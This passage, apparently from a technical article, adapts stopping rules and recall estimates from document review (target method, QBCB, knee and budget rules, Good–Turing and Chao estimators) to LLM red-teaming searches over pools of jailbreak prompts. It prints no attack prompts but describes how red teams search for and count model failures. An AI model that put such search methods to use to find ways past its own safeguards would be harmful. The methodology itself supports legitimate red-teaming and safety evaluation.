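Suppose a red team has 31 hits from the large group and none from the others. One prompt has a 60% chance of being another large-group hit, which would add 0.0308, so its expected value is 0.018. Another has a 5% chance of being a hit, but that hit would be the first of its kind, so the prompt's expected value is 0.035. Under the rule, the team runs the second prompt. If it had a supply of such prompts, it would need 20 queries on average to find the new kind. Spending those 20 queries on prompts like the first would find an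 average of 12 more copies of the old kind.

Choosing the most valuable next query this way is still greedy. Nguyen and Garnett's full method also looks ahead, like the search by Jiang and colleagues, but it chooses the imagined final batch for variety as well as high probability. In their experiments, which included drug discovery, it produced better-balanced collections than rival methods. They also proved that the limit Jiang and colleagues found for ordinary active search applies to this problem.

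Red teams would have difficulty meeting the method's requirements: a list of classes in advance, a class label for every hit and a ranker that predicts each class separately. If a class has only three hits, the ranker has almost nothing to learn from. A team could use its content policy categories as classes, but the search would then give no credit for a new weakness within a familiar category.

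### Searching for groups of failures

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, which looks for new groups as it goes. It generates questions with checkable answers and looks for recurring patterns in a model's mistakes, alternating between two ways of writing the next question. "Macro" search groups the questions so far, picks a representative of each group and asks a language model for a question on a different topic. "Micro" search makes small changes to an earlier question to see whether a failure recurs.

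A tree search divides the budget between them. It follows the branch with the highest value of

p̂ + β √(log N / n),

where p̂ is the branch's failure rate so far, n is the number of tries on that branch, N is the number on its parent, and β sets how much the search favours neglected branches. The split varied with the starting material. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, Macro search took 36% of the budget when the questions started from one general-knowledge benchmark and 76% when they started from another that tests common misconceptions.

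The model got 68% and 54% of the questions wrong in those two runs, so p̂ soon became informative. But in the example pool, 100 tries in a branch of typical prompts would have an 82% chance of producing no hits. Most branches would therefore have a p̂ of zero, and the second term would spread the queries almost evenly across branches.

A red team could adapt Macro search to a fixed pool by reserving some queries for prompts far from any it has tried. The rest of ProbeLLM is harder to transfer because it checks each response against a verified answer, using web searches and code where necessary, and a harmful request has no correct answer. The red team would also have to include the extra language-model calls in its costs.

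### Estimating the kinds not yet seen

A team that has found several kinds will want to know how many of the remaining hits are of kinds it hasn't seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, answers this for random samples. It is

n₁ / n,

where n is the number of hits in the sample and n₁ is the number whose kind appears only once. The result estimates the chance that the next random hit will be of a new kind.

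A hit removed at random from the sample would be new relative to the remaining n − 1 hits only if it was the only example of its kind. The chance of picking such a hit is n₁ / n. In a random sample, the next hit is drawn the same way as the removed one, so its chance of being new should be about the same.

Suppose a random search of the example pool finds 20 hits: 14 from the large group, two from one small group and one from each of four others. The estimate is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%. The five groups not yet seen contain 15 of the 80 remaining hits, so the true chance is 19%.

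When a ranker chooses what to review, past hits are no longer a reliable guide to future ones. The narrow ranker's first 31 hits all came from one group, so no kind appeared exactly once, and the estimated share of remaining hits that are of unseen kinds was zero. The actual share was 43% (30 of 69). A search that rewards variety can cause the opposite error. If its first 11 hits were one of each of the 11 kinds, the estimate would be 100% even though no new kinds remained.

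The estimate therefore needs hits from random queries, and in the example pool 20 of those take about 9,900 queries on average. Even then it is rough, since chance could easily have produced two single examples, or six, in place of four. It also gives a share of hits, so 5% could mean one unseen kind or five. (Chao's estimator, a relative of Good–Turing, estimates a number.)

Roitblat offers a calculation that needs only the recall and the number of documents found, but it also assumes random order. If a legal search has found 100,000 relevant documents at 80% recall, and none covers a certain topic, then with 95% confidence that topic makes up no more than 0.003% of relevant documents. A topic that rare has a 53% chance of appearing among the 25,000 missed documents. Roitblat multiplies this by the remaining 5% and concludes that the missed documents contain a new topic in at most about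 2.6% of cases.

The true maximum is higher than that figure. On the same assumptions, a topic about a third as common has an 8% chance of appearing in the missed documents but not the found ones, and a case may contain many such topics. In the example pool, a random selection of 80 hits would miss at least one of the ten small groups about 7% of the time.

### When are two hits the same kind?

All these counts depend on how the team sorts its hits. The 70 hits in the large group share a jailbreak template, so a developer looking for weaknesses would count them as one kind. Someone interested in harmful content might count a dozen kinds, because the same template can produce instructions for fraud, harassment or weapons. Either count can be useful, but a team that switches between them can make the same search look narrow or broad.

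Text similarity doesn't match either definition. If a tester translates a successful prompt into another language, Self-BLEU scores the two versions as almost unrelated, although they may exploit the same weakness. Two prompts that differ by one word can look like copies but work for different reasons.

Embeddings handle rewording better, but they tend to group prompts by subject. To deal with this, ProbeLLM has a language model describe each mistake, then embeds the description together with the question. A red team could do the same with a description of why the target failed to refuse. The groups would then depend on whether that description was right, and a language model can explain a failure convincingly without having identified its cause.

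Clustering programs involve further choices. Roitblat had to set the topic model's number of topics, and chose 100. ProbeLLM's program determines the number of groups automatically but sets aside isolated failures as noise. Those failures could be the only examples of rare weaknesses, and the Good–Turing estimate counts them as n₁. If a team discarded them, n₁ would fall to zero and the search would appear complete.

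A more direct test is to train the target to refuse one hit and then resend the others. Any that stop working probably exploited the same weakness, although such training can also make a model more cautious in general. Repeating this for every hit would take a lot of compute. Sorting the hits by hand is more practical at this scale, since the example pool has only 100. Two people could sort them separately, without seeing which search found which hit. Comparing their counts would show how much the number of kinds depends on who sorts.

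## How can a search tell that it has found most of the failures?

A team that doesn't know how many hits its pool contains can estimate recall from a random sample. Before the search, the team runs randomly chosen prompts until it has, say, ten hits, and sets them aside. During the search, it counts how many of those ten the search finds. When the search has found eight, the estimated recall is 80%.

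When a search stops as soon as its estimated recall reaches the goal, true recall is typically lower than the estimate, as Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) showed in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*. Document reviewers often use this stopping rule.

### Why the obvious rule stops too early

Their example is a collection of N documents that are all relevant, so reading half of them always gives 50% recall. The goal is 50%, and the random sample holds n documents. The rule stops when the search has reached half of the sample, and average recall at that point is

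1/2 × n/(n + 1) × (N + 1)/N.

This is below 50% unless the sample is the whole collection. For a sample of 10 from 100 documents, it is 45.9%.

The same reasoning applies to any search, because only the order of the hits matters. In the example pool, the ten sample hits divide the other 90 into 11 stretches with the same average length. When the search reaches the eighth sample hit, it has therefore found an average of 8 × 101 ÷ 11, or about 73, of the 100 hits. A team that stopped there, aiming for 80% recall, would fall short about 65% of the time.

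The estimate jumps by ten points whenever the search finds a hit from the sample, then stays flat while the search finds other hits. It is therefore most likely to be too high just after a jump, which is when the rule stops the search. Checking after every batch also gives the search many opportunities to stop early by chance, a problem statisticians call sequential bias.

Another common procedure has the same fault. Reviewers search until they find few new relevant documents, then draw a random sample from the unread documents and stop if none is relevant. Otherwise, they resume the search and test again later. Suppose a red team has found 60 of 100 hits after 10,000 queries. A random sample of 500 remaining prompts would contain no hits about 61% of the time. If the team tested three times with little progress in between, it would find no hits in at least one sample about 94% of the time.

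The countdown method estimates the total number of hits from a random sample, then stops the search when it has found the desired share of that total. A random sample of 5,000 prompts from the example pool contains ten hits on average, but about one sample in five contains 13 or more. With a target of 80%, the team would then estimate at least 130 hits and try to find at least 104. The pool contains only 100, so the team would end up running all of it. About one sample in five contains seven hits or fewer, and the team would then stop with 56 hits at most.

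### Waiting for all ten

A valid rule can use the same ten hits if the team decides beforehand how many of them the search must reach. Cormack and Grossman, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (2016), proposed the target method:

1. Label random items until ten relevant ones have come up. These form the target set.
2. Run a separate search that makes no use of the target set.
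3. Stop when the search has reached all ten.

They proved that this gives at least 70% recall with 95% confidence. Let R be the total number of hits. The search can stop with more than 30% of them missing only if none of the last 0.3R hits in its order belongs to the target set. Any given hit belongs to the set with probability 10/R, so Cormack and Grossman put the chance of stopping too early at

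(1 − 10/R)^(0.3R).

As R grows, this rises towards e^(−3), or 4.98%, so it never reaches 5%.

Lewis and colleagues found this calculation more cautious than necessary. Each of the ten target hits has a 70% chance of being among the first 70% of hits that the search finds. The search stops too early only if all ten are in that group, and the chance of that is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. Nine target hits would have been enough to keep the chance below 5% (0.7^9 is 4.0%), and ten give 95% confidence of a recall just over 74%.

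The proof works for any search order that doesn't depend on the target set. If the ranker trained on the ten target hits, it would put those same prompts near the top, and the search would stop almost at once. Anyone who writes seeds or steers the search must not see the set either.

This is awkward for a red team with a cold-start problem, because it can't use its ten hits as seeds. It could keep sampling at random until it finds an eleventh hit, then start the search with that one.

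### Choosing how many sample hits to find

The target method offers only one recall level and one confidence level. Lewis and colleagues generalize it in the Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound (QBCB) rule. The team chooses a recall goal t, a confidence level 1 − α and the number of sample hits r. The rule gives how many of those hits, j, the search must find before it stops.

Each sample hit has a probability of about t of being among the first t share of the hits in the search order. The search stops short of its goal only if at least j sample hits are in that share. The rule uses the smallest j that keeps this risk at or below α, which means the smallest j for which

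Σ C(r, k) t^k (1 − t)^(r − k) ≥ 1 − α.

The sum runs from k = 0 to k = j − 1, and C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from r. j depends only on r, t and α, so the team knows it before the search begins and never has to test a changing estimate.

For 80% recall with 95% confidence, the smallest usable sample has 14 hits, and the search must find all of them. The chance that all 14 are among the first 80% of hits is 0.8^14, or 4.4%. With 13 it would be 5.5%, which is above the 5% allowed. Larger samples allow some misses, as the table shows. The last column gives the average recall at the stopping point in a large collection, which is j ÷ (r + 1) by the same reasoning about stretches.

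| Hits in the sample | Search must find | May miss | Average recall at the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 0 | 93% |
| 22 | 21 | 1 | 91% |
| 30 | 28 | 2 | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 88% |
| 158 | 135 | 23 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 77 | 83% |

Sizes between these can be worse than smaller ones. A sample of 21 takes more work to collect than a sample of 14 and, because it still allows no misses, makes the search continue longer. Requiring the search to find every hit in the sample also makes the rule fragile, because one wrongly labelled hit could keep the search going to the end of the pool.

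### Why a larger sample can cost less

A small sample makes the search overshoot its goal. With 14 sample hits and a goal of 80%, the search finds 93% of the hits on average, and sometimes nearly all of them. The last hits usually take the most work to find. A larger sample takes more work at the start but lets the search stop closer to its goal.

Lewis and colleagues measured this trade-off on about 161,000 Reuters news stories. They ran a search for each of nine subject categories until it had covered the whole collection. For each sample size, they then drew 100 random samples and calculated the total amount of review needed to reach 80% recall with 95% confidence, including review of the sample.

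For one common but hard category, the unluckiest sample of 14 documents led to a total of 152,324 documents being reviewed, almost the whole collection. The worst case required the least review with a sample of 129. For a category of medium difficulty, the worst case with a sample of 14 required reviewing 14 times as many documents as the worst case with a sample of 30.

For stories about Algeria, which made up 0.24% of the collection, the smallest sample required the least reading overall. The search found all of them within 6,400 documents, so searching longer than necessary could never add much reading, while finding each additional Algeria story for the sample meant reading about 410 random documents. Failures are similarly rare in the example pool, but whether a small sample would also be best there depends on how far down the ranking the last failures are.

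### Rules that watch the gain curve

The target method and the QBCB rule are certification rules, which use a random sample to guarantee a recall level. Heuristic rules avoid the extra work of sampling by looking for a pattern in the search itself, but they give no guarantee.

The simplest heuristic stops the search after a set number of misses in a row, often 50 or 200. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser tool for screening medical studies that still offers this rule. It works poorly for rare failures because it can stop a search that is still finding them. A search that found one failure per 100 queries, five times the random rate in the example pool, would reach 200 straight misses and stop after about 650 queries on average.

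The same tool offers a statistical test by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen. The test assumes that recall is still below the goal and calculates how likely the recent results would be under random selection. Suppose a team wants 80% recall and has found 80 hits in 8,000 queries. If recall were below 80%, at least 21 hits would remain among the 42,000 untried prompts. A random search would then have less than a 5% chance of about 5,600 misses in a row, so the team could stop after that many. A working ranker should find the remaining hits faster than random selection, so the test is cautious in most searches.

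The knee method uses the bend in the gain curve where finds become scarce. To locate it, the program draws a straight line from the start of the curve to the current point and picks the point on the curve farthest from that line. It then compares the hit rates before and after this knee:

ρ = (hits before ÷ queries before) ÷ ((1 + hits after) ÷ queries after).

The search stops once it has covered at least 1,000 items and ρ has reached 156 minus the number of hits found so far, counting at most 150 hits. This threshold falls from 156 with no hits to 6 with 150 or more. Cormack and Grossman set it high when there are few hits because the slope is then unreliable. They chose these constants by trial on document collections, including a private one with 63 review criteria.

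Suppose the search of the example pool has found 80 hits by the knee at query 8,000 and finds no more after it. The hit rate before the knee is 1 in 100, so ρ after n more queries is n ÷ 100. The threshold is 156 − 80 = 76, so the search continues for 7,600 queries past the knee. A single hit after the knee would nearly double that number. Since the pool has only 100 hits, the threshold cannot fall below 156 − 100 = 56.

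Cormack and Grossman's budget method replaces the high threshold with a minimum amount of searching. In a collection of C items with R hits, the target method needs about 10C/R random labels to build its target set. The budget method uses a similar number of labels in the ranked search instead. R is unknown, so the method substitutes the number of hits found so far, which can only make the budget larger. The search stops when it has both used this budget and reached a ρ of 6, or when it has covered 75% of the collection. In the example above, the budget is 10 × 50,000 ÷ 80 = 6,250 queries. The team has already run that many, so the search stops only 600 queries after the knee.

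### Tests on 555 topics

Cormack and Grossman tested their three rules on 555 topics from eight test collections, using the same version of AutoTAR for every search. The table gives the average number of documents read, with average recall in brackets.

| Collection | Relevant documents per topic | Target | Knee | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At Home | 23–17,135 | 44,079 (91%) | 5,244 (93%) | 43,896 (97%) |
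| Kaine emails | 14,341–166,118 | 119,644 (92%) | 172,774 (98%) | 172,774 (98%) |
| Hospital records | 180–19,182 | 14,440 (89%) | 19,387 (97%) | 19,418 (97%) |
| Reuters subjects | 5–381,327 | 83,412 (88%) | 60,645 (94%) | 70,601 (94%) |
| Filtering | 12–610 | 133,788 (93%) | 3,857 (99%) | 143,798 (100%) |
| Intersection | 21–349 | 174,415 (92%) | 153,638 (96%) | 190,671 (99%) |
| Robust 2004 | 4–161 | 169,907 (94%) | 7,575 (100%) | 162,673 (100%) |
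| Robust 2005 | 17–376 | 155,405 (92%) | 8,444 (96%) | 134,719 (100%) |

The knee and budget methods each reached 70% recall on about 99% of the topics. The target method did so on at least 96% of topics in seven collections but on only 89% in Robust 2004. The proof doesn't allow for such a large shortfall over 249 topics, and Cormack and Grossman say the method's overall reliability is well above 95%, so the 89% may be a misprint.

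The knee method required far less review than the other two methods when relevant documents were few. On the Filtering topics, most of which had 100 relevant documents or fewer, it found 99% of the relevant documents after review of about 0.5% of the collection. The other two methods required more than 30 times as much review, because the amount they need rises as relevant documents become rarer.

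The exception was the Intersection collection, whose topics each combined two news subjects. A document was relevant only if it belonged to both. The ranker did poorly on these topics, and the knee method stopped only after nearly a fifth of the collection had been read, on average. Hits in a pool of attack prompts may be more like these documents, since a hit must also meet two conditions: it must ask for something harmful, and its wording must get past the model's training.

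Later tests on smaller collections reversed the ranking of the knee and budget methods. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) ran 30 searches on each of 94 datasets, which typically held a few thousand documents with fewer than 100 relevant ones. The knee method stopped the search in only 34% of runs, and in the rest reviewers would have read every document. The budget method read 35% of the documents on average and reached 80% recall in 99% of runs.

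The size of the collection probably explains the difference. The knee method's wait depends on how many hits the search has found and how far apart they are, so it covers a small part of a large collection but may exceed what is left of a small one. The budget grows with C/R, which is about 15,000 for a topic with 35 relevant documents in Robust 2004 but only 500 in the example pool. The budget method might well require less review than the knee method in that pool.

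In the same tests, the target method reached 70% recall in 97% of runs, as the 2.8% risk predicts.

### Estimating how many hits remain

Other rules use what the search has learned to estimate the number of hits still missing. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, use the ranker's own probabilities. If a ranker gives each of 100 prompts a 2% chance of being a hit, it predicts two hits among them. Their Quant rule estimates recall as

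(sum of probabilities for tried prompts) ÷ (sum for all prompts).

It stops when this reaches the goal. A stricter version, QuantCI, first subtracts two standard deviations from the estimate.

The rule depends on accurate probabilities, and when hits are rare, even small errors matter. If a ranker's probabilities were 0.1 percentage points too high for each of 45,000 untried prompts, the rule would overestimate the number of remaining hits by 45. If the probabilities were too low, the estimate could leave out almost all the remaining hits.

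Yang and colleagues compared ten heuristic rules over 450 simulated searches of Reuters stories. At a recall goal of 70%, QuantCI and the knee method took about 2.4 times as much review effort as stopping at the ideal moment, Quant took 2.9 times as much, and the budget method took 4.0 times as much. At lower goals, Quant and QuantCI took much less effort than the knee method, which ignores the goal. But for categories that were hard to classify, Quant underestimated the number of relevant documents remaining and stopped too early. On the datasets that Bron and colleagues used, Quant stopped too late, reaching an average recall of 98% when the goal was 70%.

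Bron and colleagues propose an estimate borrowed from ecology. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from how often they recapture the same animals: if they have seen most of their animals only once, they have probably missed many others. In the search version, five selection methods take turns proposing documents. Four use different classifiers and one chooses at random, and each keeps its own record of what it has found. Chao's estimator puts the number of relevant documents that none of them has found at

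f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂),

where f₁ is the number that exactly one method has found and f₂ the number that exactly two have found. In one run, the search had found 92 relevant documents after 500 labels, 40 of them through one method and 33 through two. The estimate was 40² ÷ 66, or about 24 more, for a total of 116. The true total was 120.

The estimator assumes that the methods search independently. But they all learn from word weights, so all four classifiers may miss a document with unusual wording. The safer version of the rule, which uses the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, reached a recall goal of 80% in only 65% of runs, although its average recall was 83%. It also needs five relevant documents to start, and a red team might have to run about 2,500 random prompts to find five failures.

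Point-process rules extend the gain curve into the part of the ranking that the search hasn't reached. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (Stevenson and Bin-Hezam, 2023) fits a declining curve to the hit rate so far. The area under the rest of the curve is the expected number of remaining hits, and a Poisson distribution, which describes random counts, gives an upper limit for that number.

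Suppose the fitted rate at query x is 0.03 × e^(−x/2,500) hits per query. By query 5,000, the search has found 65 hits, and the curve predicts ten more, with an upper limit of 16. The search stops because the lower estimate of recall is 65 ÷ (65 + 16), or 80%. If 35 hits remained because the ranker had never learned to recognize them, true recall would be 65%, and the curve would not show the shortfall.

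In tests with a goal of 90%, the rule's preferred curve met the goal on 27 of 30 medical reviews, with 15% of the documents read on average. In the other three, the last relevant documents came after long runs of irrelevant ones. When Stevenson and Bin-Hezam applied the same curve to 29 rankings from other systems, many of them less effective, it met the goal only 35% of the time. A curve that declines more slowly met it 84% of the time but required much more reading. Lowering the rule's confidence setting from 80% to 20% reduced the share of reviews that met the goal only from 90% to 87%, so the setting is not a guarantee.

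*Combining Counting Processes and Classification Improves a Stopping Rule* (Bin-Hezam and Stevenson, 2023) added a classifier's predictions for the unread documents. On the first of the medical collections, this roughly halved the reading, and every review still met the 90% recall goal. The classifier needed a correction for the rarity of relevant documents. Without it, a search of Enron emails with the same goal stopped at 79% recall.

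S-CAL estimates the number of relevant documents during the search by having reviewers label only part of each batch. If they label 10 documents out of a batch of 100 and find two relevant ones, the program counts 20 for the batch. Further down the ranking, the batches get larger and reviewers label a smaller share of each. Cormack and Grossman (2016), in *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification*, report that the labelling effort therefore grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson report that, with a recall goal of 90% on the Florida governor's emails, S-CAL averaged 90.3% but reached the goal on only 22 of the 34 topics. S-CAL produces a classifier rather than a set of checked failures, so a red team would still have to run the prompts it flagged.

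### Stopping when the answer is clear

Some recent stopping rules don't use a recall target. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) argues that a recall threshold can force reviewers to continue even when more evidence wouldn't change the answer. It proposes stopping when the evidence is sufficient for the decision. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also accounts for the cost of screening and the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

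Some red-teaming decisions don't require high recall. If one severe failure is enough to delay a release, the team can report it without first finding 80% of the failures. But a developer who wants to train the model on its failures, or claim that few remain, still needs to know how many the search has missed.

Other researchers keep the recall goal but train a model to decide when to stop. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam, 2025) trains one model for several recall goals and reports good results on six document collections. To train a similar model, a red team would need fully labelled pools from earlier tests.

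### Which assumptions hold for attack prompts?

The target method and the QBCB rule apply to attack prompts almost unchanged. They need a fixed pool, a random sample and a search that doesn't use the sample. They work even if the hits don't resemble one another or the ranker is poor, and they work just as well with a fixed ordering.

The target's responses vary randomly, so if the search resends a sample prompt that failed before, the target may refuse this time, and the search will appear to have missed a hit. The team can avoid this by saving the first result and using it when the search reaches that prompt. The guarantee then covers prompts that would fail on the team's single try, not every prompt that might fail after more tries. Saving the results doesn't correct the judge's errors.

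The guarantee fails if the pool changes. Many red-teaming tools write new variations of a successful attack during the search, and those prompts had no chance of being in the original sample. Updating the target model halfway through has a similar effect, because the prompts that caused failures in the sample may no longer do so.

The heuristic rules rely on a stronger assumption about the pool, generally that hits become steadily scarcer, so a long flat stretch in the gain curve means the search is nearly complete. But a pool of attack prompts may contain separate groups of hits, and the curve can rise again when the search reaches a new group.

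In the earlier pool, 70 hits come from one jailbreak template and 30 from ten small groups. Suppose the ranker finds all 70 in the first 1,400 queries and then does no better than random on the rest. The knee method's threshold is 156 − 70 = 86, and the hits so far have come once every 20 queries, so the method stops after 86 × 20 = 1,720 misses in a row. There is about a one-in-three chance that the next 1,720 queries contain no hit. The team would then stop with 70% recall, having found only one of the 11 kinds of failure. Under the QBCB rule with 14 sample hits, the search could stop there only if all 14 came from the large group, which would happen in fewer than 1 in 200 samples.

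## What does a recall guarantee cost when failures are rare?

The QBCB rule needs at least 14 hits from a random sample to guarantee 80% recall with 95% confidence. If one prompt in 500 is a hit, a team must make thousands of random queries to find that many, and a better ranker doesn't reduce the number of queries.

### The price of 14 random hits

Suppose a pool of N prompts contains R hits, and a team runs prompts in random order until it has r of them. As before, the hits divide the N − R misses into R + 1 stretches with the same average length. Getting through r stretches and r hits takes an average of

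r(N − R)/(R + 1) + r = r(N + 1)/(R + 1)

queries. That is a share of about r/(R + 1) of the pool. The share depends on the number of hits in the pool, but not on the number of prompts.

The table applies the formula to a pool of 50,000 prompts with r = 14. The fourth column assumes a perfect ranker, which puts every hit ahead of every miss, so it gives the lowest possible total for sample and search combined. The last column gives the total needed for the same guarantee when searching in random order, if the team somehow knows how many hits there are.

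| Hits in the pool | Sample queries | Share of the pool | Total with a perfect ranker | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 1.4% | 1,600 | 41,000 |
| 100 | 6,900 | 14% | 7,000 | 43,000 |
| 20 | 33,300 | 67% | 33,300 | 45,000 |
| Fewer than 14 | 50,000 | 100% | 50,000 | More than 45,000 |

With 100 hits in the pool, even a perfect ranker can't reduce a guaranteed search to fewer than about a sixth of the runs that random order needs. With 20 hits, it can save only about a quarter of the runs. With fewer than 14, the team runs the whole pool trying to complete its sample, which leaves nothing to search.

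These are averages, and in the example pool about one team in 20 would need more than 9,900 queries to find its 14 hits. A team also doesn't know in advance which row of the table applies. If it has found only three hits after 7,000 queries, the full sample will probably take more than 30,000, and the team may prefer to give up the guarantee.

A larger pool with the same prevalence needs the same number of sample queries. For 500,000 prompts with 1,000 hits, the sample takes about 7,000 queries, or 1.4% of the pool. But adding 50,000 prompts that never work to the example pool would double the sample size. A generator that produces many weak prompts therefore increases the number of queries the guarantee requires, even if the ranker would rank those prompts last.

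A recall guarantee usually takes much less work in document reviews. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, tested stopping rules on 81 datasets, most of them from systematic reviews. Finding 15 relevant records at random meant reading between 40 and 1,800 records, 300 on average. On average, 5% of the records were relevant, and the researchers left out many datasets with a prevalence below 1%. Finding 15 hits in the example pool would take about 7,400 queries.

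Repke and colleagues didn't count this sampling in their totals because they assumed reviewers already knew some relevant records. A red team can't replace the sampling with attacks it already knows. The guarantee requires a random sample of the hits, and known attacks are likely to be the ones a ranker finds most easily.

### How far the search still has to run

The search can't stop until it has found all 14 sample hits. In the example pool, it therefore finds about 94 of the 100 hits on average, well above the goal of 80.

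Some of the sample queries reduce the cost of the search. Lewis and colleagues assumed that different people would review the sample and the ranked documents, so a document that appeared in both cost twice. A red team that reuses its saved sample results avoids the second cost, which cuts the search's queries by about 14% in the example pool. If the ranking reaches the last sample hit at position L, the total is about

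6,900 + 0.86L.

The team can also count the sample hits as finds, even if the ranking never reaches them. With a sample of 14 hits, this adds nothing to the final list, because the search must reach all 14 before it stops. With a sample of 50 hits, the search may stop with five still unreached, and the team can add those five to its list.

However, the team must not train the ranker on the sample's hits, because the search would then reach them too early. Training on the sample's misses wouldn't break the guarantee, because they carry no information about which hits are in the sample. But random misses improve a ranker little, and leaving out the whole sample is simpler. If the team has no other seed, it needs about 495 more queries to find a fifteenth hit to use as one.

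Random order needs 43,000 queries. To match that, the ranking must reach the last sample hit by about position 41,900. A random order would reach the 94th hit at about position 46,700, so a ranker slightly better than random is enough. Larger savings depend on how quickly the ranker finds the last few hits.

Suppose two rankers both find 80 hits in their first 5,000 prompts. The first then finds one hit every 500 prompts and reaches the 94th at position 12,000. If that is the last sample hit, the total is about 17,300 queries. The second ranker does no better than random after the 80th hit, so its search runs to about position 36,000 on average, for a total of about 38,000 queries. The two gain curves are identical up to the team's goal of 80%, but the second search takes more than twice as many queries. If the second ranker had needed 15,900 prompts to find its first 80 hits, as in the earlier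 extrapolation, the total would be about 41,000 queries, only slightly fewer than in random order.

A larger sample helps the second ranker but not the first. With 30 sample hits, the search must find 28 of them and stops at about the 91st hit on average. The second ranker's total queries fall from 38,000 to about 35,000. The first ranker's rise from 17,300 to about 22,000 because the sample alone now takes 14,900. A sample with 14 hits is therefore a sensible default in a pool with so few hits, unless the team expects the ranker to miss whole groups of hits.

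### Checking the untried prompts

A team can also search first and sample afterwards. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) applies its test to a random sample of the documents left unread after a ranked search.

For a sample that turns up nothing, the calculation is short. If K hits remain among U untried prompts, then the chance that n random queries find none of them is about

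(1 − n/U)^K.

Suppose the team has found 80 hits in 5,000 queries. As before, a recall below 80% would mean at least 21 hits remain, this time among 45,000 untried prompts. The chance that 6,000 random queries would miss all 21 is (1 − 6,000/45,000)^21, or just under 5%. If the team makes those queries and finds no hits, it can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 20 hits remain. The total is 11,000 queries, well below the 17,300 that the better ranker needs under the QBCB rule.

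The check is also more convenient. The ranker can train on every label from the search. The team draws the sample only after deciding to check, so it can use the gain curve to decide when to do so.

But the example pool would probably fail this check, even though the team has met its goal. With 20 hits remaining, recall is 80%, and 6,000 random queries would miss all 20 only about 6% of the time. The pool would have an even chance of passing only once about five hits remained, so the team has to search well past its goal, as it does under the QBCB rule.

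Suppose the team uses the better ranker and waits until it has found 94 hits in 12,000 queries. It must then rule out 24 or more remaining hits, which takes about 4,500 queries without a hit. If six hits are actually left, the team would pass this check 47% of the time, for a total of about 16,500 queries. It could instead decide beforehand to allow one hit in the check, which would then take about 6,700 queries and pass about 71% of the time, for a total of 18,700. Given the chance of failing the check, this approach doesn't clearly require fewer queries than the QBCB rule.

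A failed check still supports a weaker claim. If the team had found three more hits in the 6,000 queries after the 80th hit, it could say with 95% confidence that at most 55 hits had remained before the check. It would then have found 83 of at most 135 hits, a recall of at least 61%.

The check also requires a larger sample when the search has found fewer hits. For a goal of 80%, a sample without a hit must cover about 1.5% of the untried prompts if the search has found 800 hits, 13% if it has found 80 and 45% if it has found 16. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen give an example from a review of 5,999 documents, of which 47 were relevant, with a recall goal of 95%. When the search had found 45, 5,029 documents were left, and the reviewers had to rule out that three or more of them were relevant. By the formula above, they would have to read almost 3,200 random documents without finding a relevant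 one. In another review, they had to rule out 13 relevant documents among 3,369, which would take only about 700 readings.

Across 21 datasets with the same 95% goal, the random check missed it in 3.3% of runs and saved an average of 15% of the reading. Repke and colleagues tested this calculation on ranked documents, without a separate random sample, and compared it with the QBCB rule. The table shows their results for an 80% recall goal. Extra work is the share of the remaining records that reviewers read after reaching the goal.

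| Rule | Runs that missed the goal | Average recall | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test | 0% | 98% | 23% |
| QBCB, sample not counted | 1% | 97% | 42% |

Both rules were safe and far exceeded the goal, even though relevant documents were much more common than hits are in the example pool. Müller-Hansen co-wrote both studies, as the later paper discloses.

### Why a failed check can't be repeated until it passes

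The 5% risk applies to one check. If a team fails it, searches a little more and draws a new sample, it gets another chance to pass by luck.

Suppose the pool contains 110 hits and the team has found 80. It needs 88 for 80% recall. The first check would have a 1.4% chance of passing wrongly and would find four more hits on average. With 84 hits, the second check would have a 2.9% chance of passing wrongly and would find about three more. With 87 hits, the third would have a 4.4% chance, and any further hit would bring the team to its goal. The total risk of stopping too early is about 8%, even though each check's risk is below 5%.

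The problem grows with the number of hits, because each failed check closes a smaller share of the gap to the team's goal. If the pool contained 1,030 hits and the team had found 800, it would need 24 more but would find only three or four in each check. If it found none through the ranked search between checks, it might run seven or eight checks, and the risk of a wrong pass would be about one in four.

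The team can avoid this by dividing the risk in advance. If it plans at most two checks, it can allow each a 2.5% risk. The first check after the 80th hit would then take about 7,200 queries without finding a failure, instead of 6,000.

Continuing one random sample is less risky than drawing new ones between rounds of searching. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated a million random samples in six scenarios, using their test to decide when each sample could end. When recall started below the goal, sampling stopped too early in almost exactly 5% of cases. One reason is that any hits found in the sample also raise recall. They did not prove that this result always holds, and they left a formal treatment of repeated testing to future work.

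*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) provides a formal alternative. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. The team can therefore check the interval after every query and stop whenever it likes. Here it would stop once the upper limit on the remaining hits fell to 20. The interval is wider than a single planned check of the same size would give. The guarantee also applies only to random draws from one fixed set, so the team couldn't alternate between random queries and ranked search without changing the calculation.

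### Estimating a failure rate instead

For decisions that depend on how often a model fails, a team doesn't need to find most of the failures. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of the prompts in a pool are hits, it needs about 1,500 random queries without a hit.

A low failure rate among the untried prompts doesn't imply high recall. If 0.1% of 45,000 untried prompts are hits, 45 hits remain. Recall would then be 90% for a team that has found 400 hits, but 64% for a team that has found 80.

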